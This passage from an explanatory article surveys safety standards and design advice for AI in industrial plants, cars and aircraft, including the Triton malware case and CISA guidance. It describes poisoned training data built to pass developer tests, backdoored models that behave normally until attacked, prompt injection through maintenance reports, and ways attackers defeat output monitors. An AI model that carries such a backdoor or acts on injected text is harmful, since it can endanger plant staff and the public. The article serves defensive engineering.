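The model that sets the chlorine dose belongs at level C, even though it isn't part of the cut-off, because the plant has to rely on the cut-off each time the model sets an overdose. A company can't exempt its AI from safety rules just because a separate emergency stop exists.

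TR 5469 also covers attacks, but only those specific to AI. It warns that an attacker can design poison so that the model passes the developer's tests. It suggests brief retraining on protected data, among other measures, but this now looks weak because Pawelczyk and colleagues found that further training on clean data typically left targeted poison in place. Its design advice, which holds up better, is to use a non-AI backup or a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, much like the Simplex design described earlier.

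TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. The series will also discuss how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, according to a summary of the proposal by BSI, the British standards body. The series is still in draft. The comment period for the third part, on examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

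### Cars

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. For AI they can add ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It covers unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. That list doesn't include deliberate attacks, so carmakers also need a security standard.

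Its main contribution is to treat data as a safety matter. Developers have to write requirements for each dataset, analyse how its gaps could endanger people, and maintain it after the car goes on sale. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the aim as finding insufficiencies in a dataset that could affect safety. A developer looking for missing examples won't necessarily notice planted ones, but finding either requires good records of where the data came from. ISO's August 2024 draft also has a clause on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a model already in use, the steps a carmaker would need to take after discovering poisoned data.

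*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the safety target for the whole car into an acceptable error rate for the AI. Setting that rate is hard. In the earlier road sign tests, most cars remembered signs they had seen, so the same error rate per image could lead to very different behaviour on the road.

ISO has marked the document for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first part of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. This part will only define terms and concepts, and the parts with requirements are probably years away.

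### Aircraft

Aviation authorities grade software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only learned components that finish learning before they enter service, and none at levels A or B. Its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has also started with fixed models and low levels. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to demonstrate the safety of a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and pilots can ignore its suggestions.

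Freezing the model before it enters service improves security, because nobody can poison it through the inputs it receives in flight. An attacker would have to tamper with the data used to train the next version.

Standards bodies in Europe and the United States are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for learned components in aircraft. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes it as building on DO-178C, the established guidance for aviation software, and covering first the design of the model and then its implementation on the aircraft's own hardware. According to the paper, regulators will probably accept the standard as a way of showing compliance. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and SAE International (2025) was then aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*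 lists a companion report on information security as due at the end of 2026 and another with supporting information in June 2027.

In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would carry the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its guidance (EASA (2026)). A second rule proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey (2025), *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

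The table compares the two published documents with EASA's approach.

| Document | Data integrity | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Check the credibility of sources; control access; record provenance | Watch the model's inputs, outputs and internal state | A non-AI backup, or fixed limits on the output |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Analyse, verify and maintain each dataset | Collect data from cars in use and re-examine the safety argument | Technical safety measures in operation, alongside those of ISO 26262 |
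| EASA's approach | Show how datasets were selected, labelled and protected | Look for drift, misuse and cyber threats after deployment | Human override and recovery, with training |

None of the three sets a figure for resistance to attack, such as a number of poisoned examples that a model must withstand.

### Joining safety and security

IEC 61508 deals with attackers briefly. If engineers find that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, gives the details. Under IEC 62443, a plant divides its equipment into zones, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is meant to stop casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 to stop skilled attackers with extensive resources.

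Engineers can't convert a safety integrity level (SIL), which describes a failure rate, into an IEC 62443 security level, which describes the attacker a system should withstand. A cut-off can therefore have SIL 3 and almost no security. IEC 62443 also covers much of the conventional cybersecurity that the draft AI standard prEN 18282 leaves out.

The equivalent for cars is ISO/SAE 21434, under which carmakers identify possible attacks, rate how feasible and harmful each is, and repeat this as new weaknesses are found during the car's life. For industrial plants, IEC TR 63069 offers principles for doing safety and security work together. Security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures shouldn't weaken security, and neither should interfere with the other.

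Security and safety requirements can be hard to meet together. A login screen that locks after three wrong passwords improves security, but it could keep a panicking operator from stopping a machine. Security staff who find an infected controller may want to disconnect it at once, even if it keeps a reactor cool. TR 5469 acknowledges that properties that help a model resist attacks can conflict with those that functional safety requires.

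Updates cause the most persistent conflict between safety certification and security. An assessor certifies a particular version of the software, so after a change somebody has to work out which evidence is still valid. But security depends on changing software quickly. If a supplier issues a patch every month and reassessment takes six months, the plant has to run either software with known weaknesses or software that nobody has assessed.

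The usual solution is to make the certified part small and isolated, so that it rarely needs a patch, and to update the equipment around it freely. A large model can't be made that small, but its operator can prepare in case someone discovers that it was poisoned. Reapproving a retrained model may take months, whereas an earlier, already approved version could return to service much sooner. So the operator should store the assessment records with each old checkpoint. It should also keep the matching hardware and software, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance requires a new analysis when the platform changes.

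### When attackers go for the protective layer

In August 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the process, although nothing was wrong with it. Investigators found that intruders had moved through the plant's network to a workstation for programming the controllers and used it to install malware, now known as Triton, on them. The controllers were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, a widely used make certified to SIL 3. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

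The intruders seem to have caused the shutdown by mistake. Each controller has redundant processors that check one another, and when a check failed, the controller moved the plant to a safe state. The fail-safe design worked and exposed the attack. FireEye, the security company that investigated, believed the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage. With control of the safety layer, they could have stopped it from shutting down the plant while they pushed the process into a dangerous condition.

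Certification to SIL 3 didn't keep the attackers out. The methods in IEC 61508 reduce programming errors but can't rule them out. As Schneider Electric disclosed in January 2018, the malware exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware to gain higher privileges. Attackers can search for and exploit errors that cause no trouble in normal operation. Plant staff also helped the attackers by leaving the controllers' physical key switches, which can block reprogramming, in the position that allows it.

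The attack did not involve AI, but it shows why a backup controller needs an update system separate from the AI model's. An AI system can also create a new route for attackers, because it needs a connection to get data from the plant.

### Advice for plants that use AI

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries issued guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends that plants push data out to the AI system and give it no lasting access to the control network. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no open connection back to the machinery.

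They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because these models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. Prompt injection strengthens the case. If a model that reads maintenance reports is used to decide whether to stop a pump, anyone who can write a report can try to influence the decision.

For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise operators to:

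- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system
- maintain a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore from a backup
- add the AI's new ways of failing, and how to bypass it, to existing safety and incident procedures

The agencies mention falling performance as a possible trigger, and a threshold based on it makes sense for a model that slowly becomes less accurate. But a model with a backdoor performs normally until the attack, so at least one threshold should be based on a physical measurement, such as the chlorine level at an independent sensor.

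Keeping a person in the loop has limits too. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice. In the water plant, waiting for a person's approval let bad water through. People can also intervene wrongly. In an example from TR 5469, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice, and the driver, who can't see the ice and doesn't know why the car slowed, takes over. Operators who rarely run a plant by hand may lose the skill, so the agencies want them to keep practising.

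The guidance is voluntary and leaves plants with few standards to follow. The agencies note that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Should AI stay outside the safety function?

Many engineers would keep AI out of safety functions entirely. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system designed this way, in which an AI model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a closed space and shows operators the result. A separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic, so it still works if somebody poisons the model.

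The developers place their model at usage level D, where AI has no effect on the safety function. That seems a little generous. An operator who trusts a false prediction might walk into a room full of hydrogen or delay an evacuation, and the automatic shutdown wouldn't undo the mistake. Level C would be more cautious. Even so, the design is sound, because the automatic shutdown doesn't depend on model weights that nobody can check.

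The opposing argument is that some dangers have no good conventional detector. A simple circuit can measure chlorine, but it can't recognise a child stepping off a pavement. EASA likewise notes that some uses of AI improve safety in ways conventional methods can't. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes putting AI inside critical functions and pairing it with a monitor that engineers can verify, which moves the system to a safe state when it detects a failure. The paper presents this design as a path to certification under ISO 26262.

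The monitor can only enforce rules that somebody can write down and check. For example, it can flag a pedestrian who vanishes between one image and the next. But if an attacker hides the pedestrian from the start, the monitor needs radar or some other way of detecting people, and a monitor that could find every pedestrian by itself would make the AI unnecessary.

There is a useful compromise for plants that already have a conventional safety function, which is to let the AI trigger a stop but never prevent one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conventional detector misses 1 gas leak in 100 and an AI detector misses 1 in 20, independently. The share of leaks that the plant misses depends on the rule:

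stop if either detects a leak: 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 2,000

stop only if both do: 1 − (99/100 × 19/20) ≈ 6 in 100

If an attacker silences the AI under the first rule, the plant misses 1 leak in 100, the same as without the AI. Under the second rule, the same attacker can prevent every stop. The plant's safety case should therefore claim only the 1-in-100 miss rate and not rely on any improvement from the AI. The attacker could still use the AI to cause needless stops, so the first rule works best where stopping costs little.

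Where a conventional function can do the job, present evidence clearly favors keeping AI out of it. Nobody can test a model for 3,400 years or determine how it will behave by reading its weights, and the tools for finding backdoors miss many of them. Self-driving cars can't keep AI out, but a limited role for it is defensible if the model stays fixed between approved updates and an independent sensor and controller can still stop the car. EASA's initial ban on learned components at levels A and B follows similar reasoning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will revisit the ban as methods for assuring such components improve.
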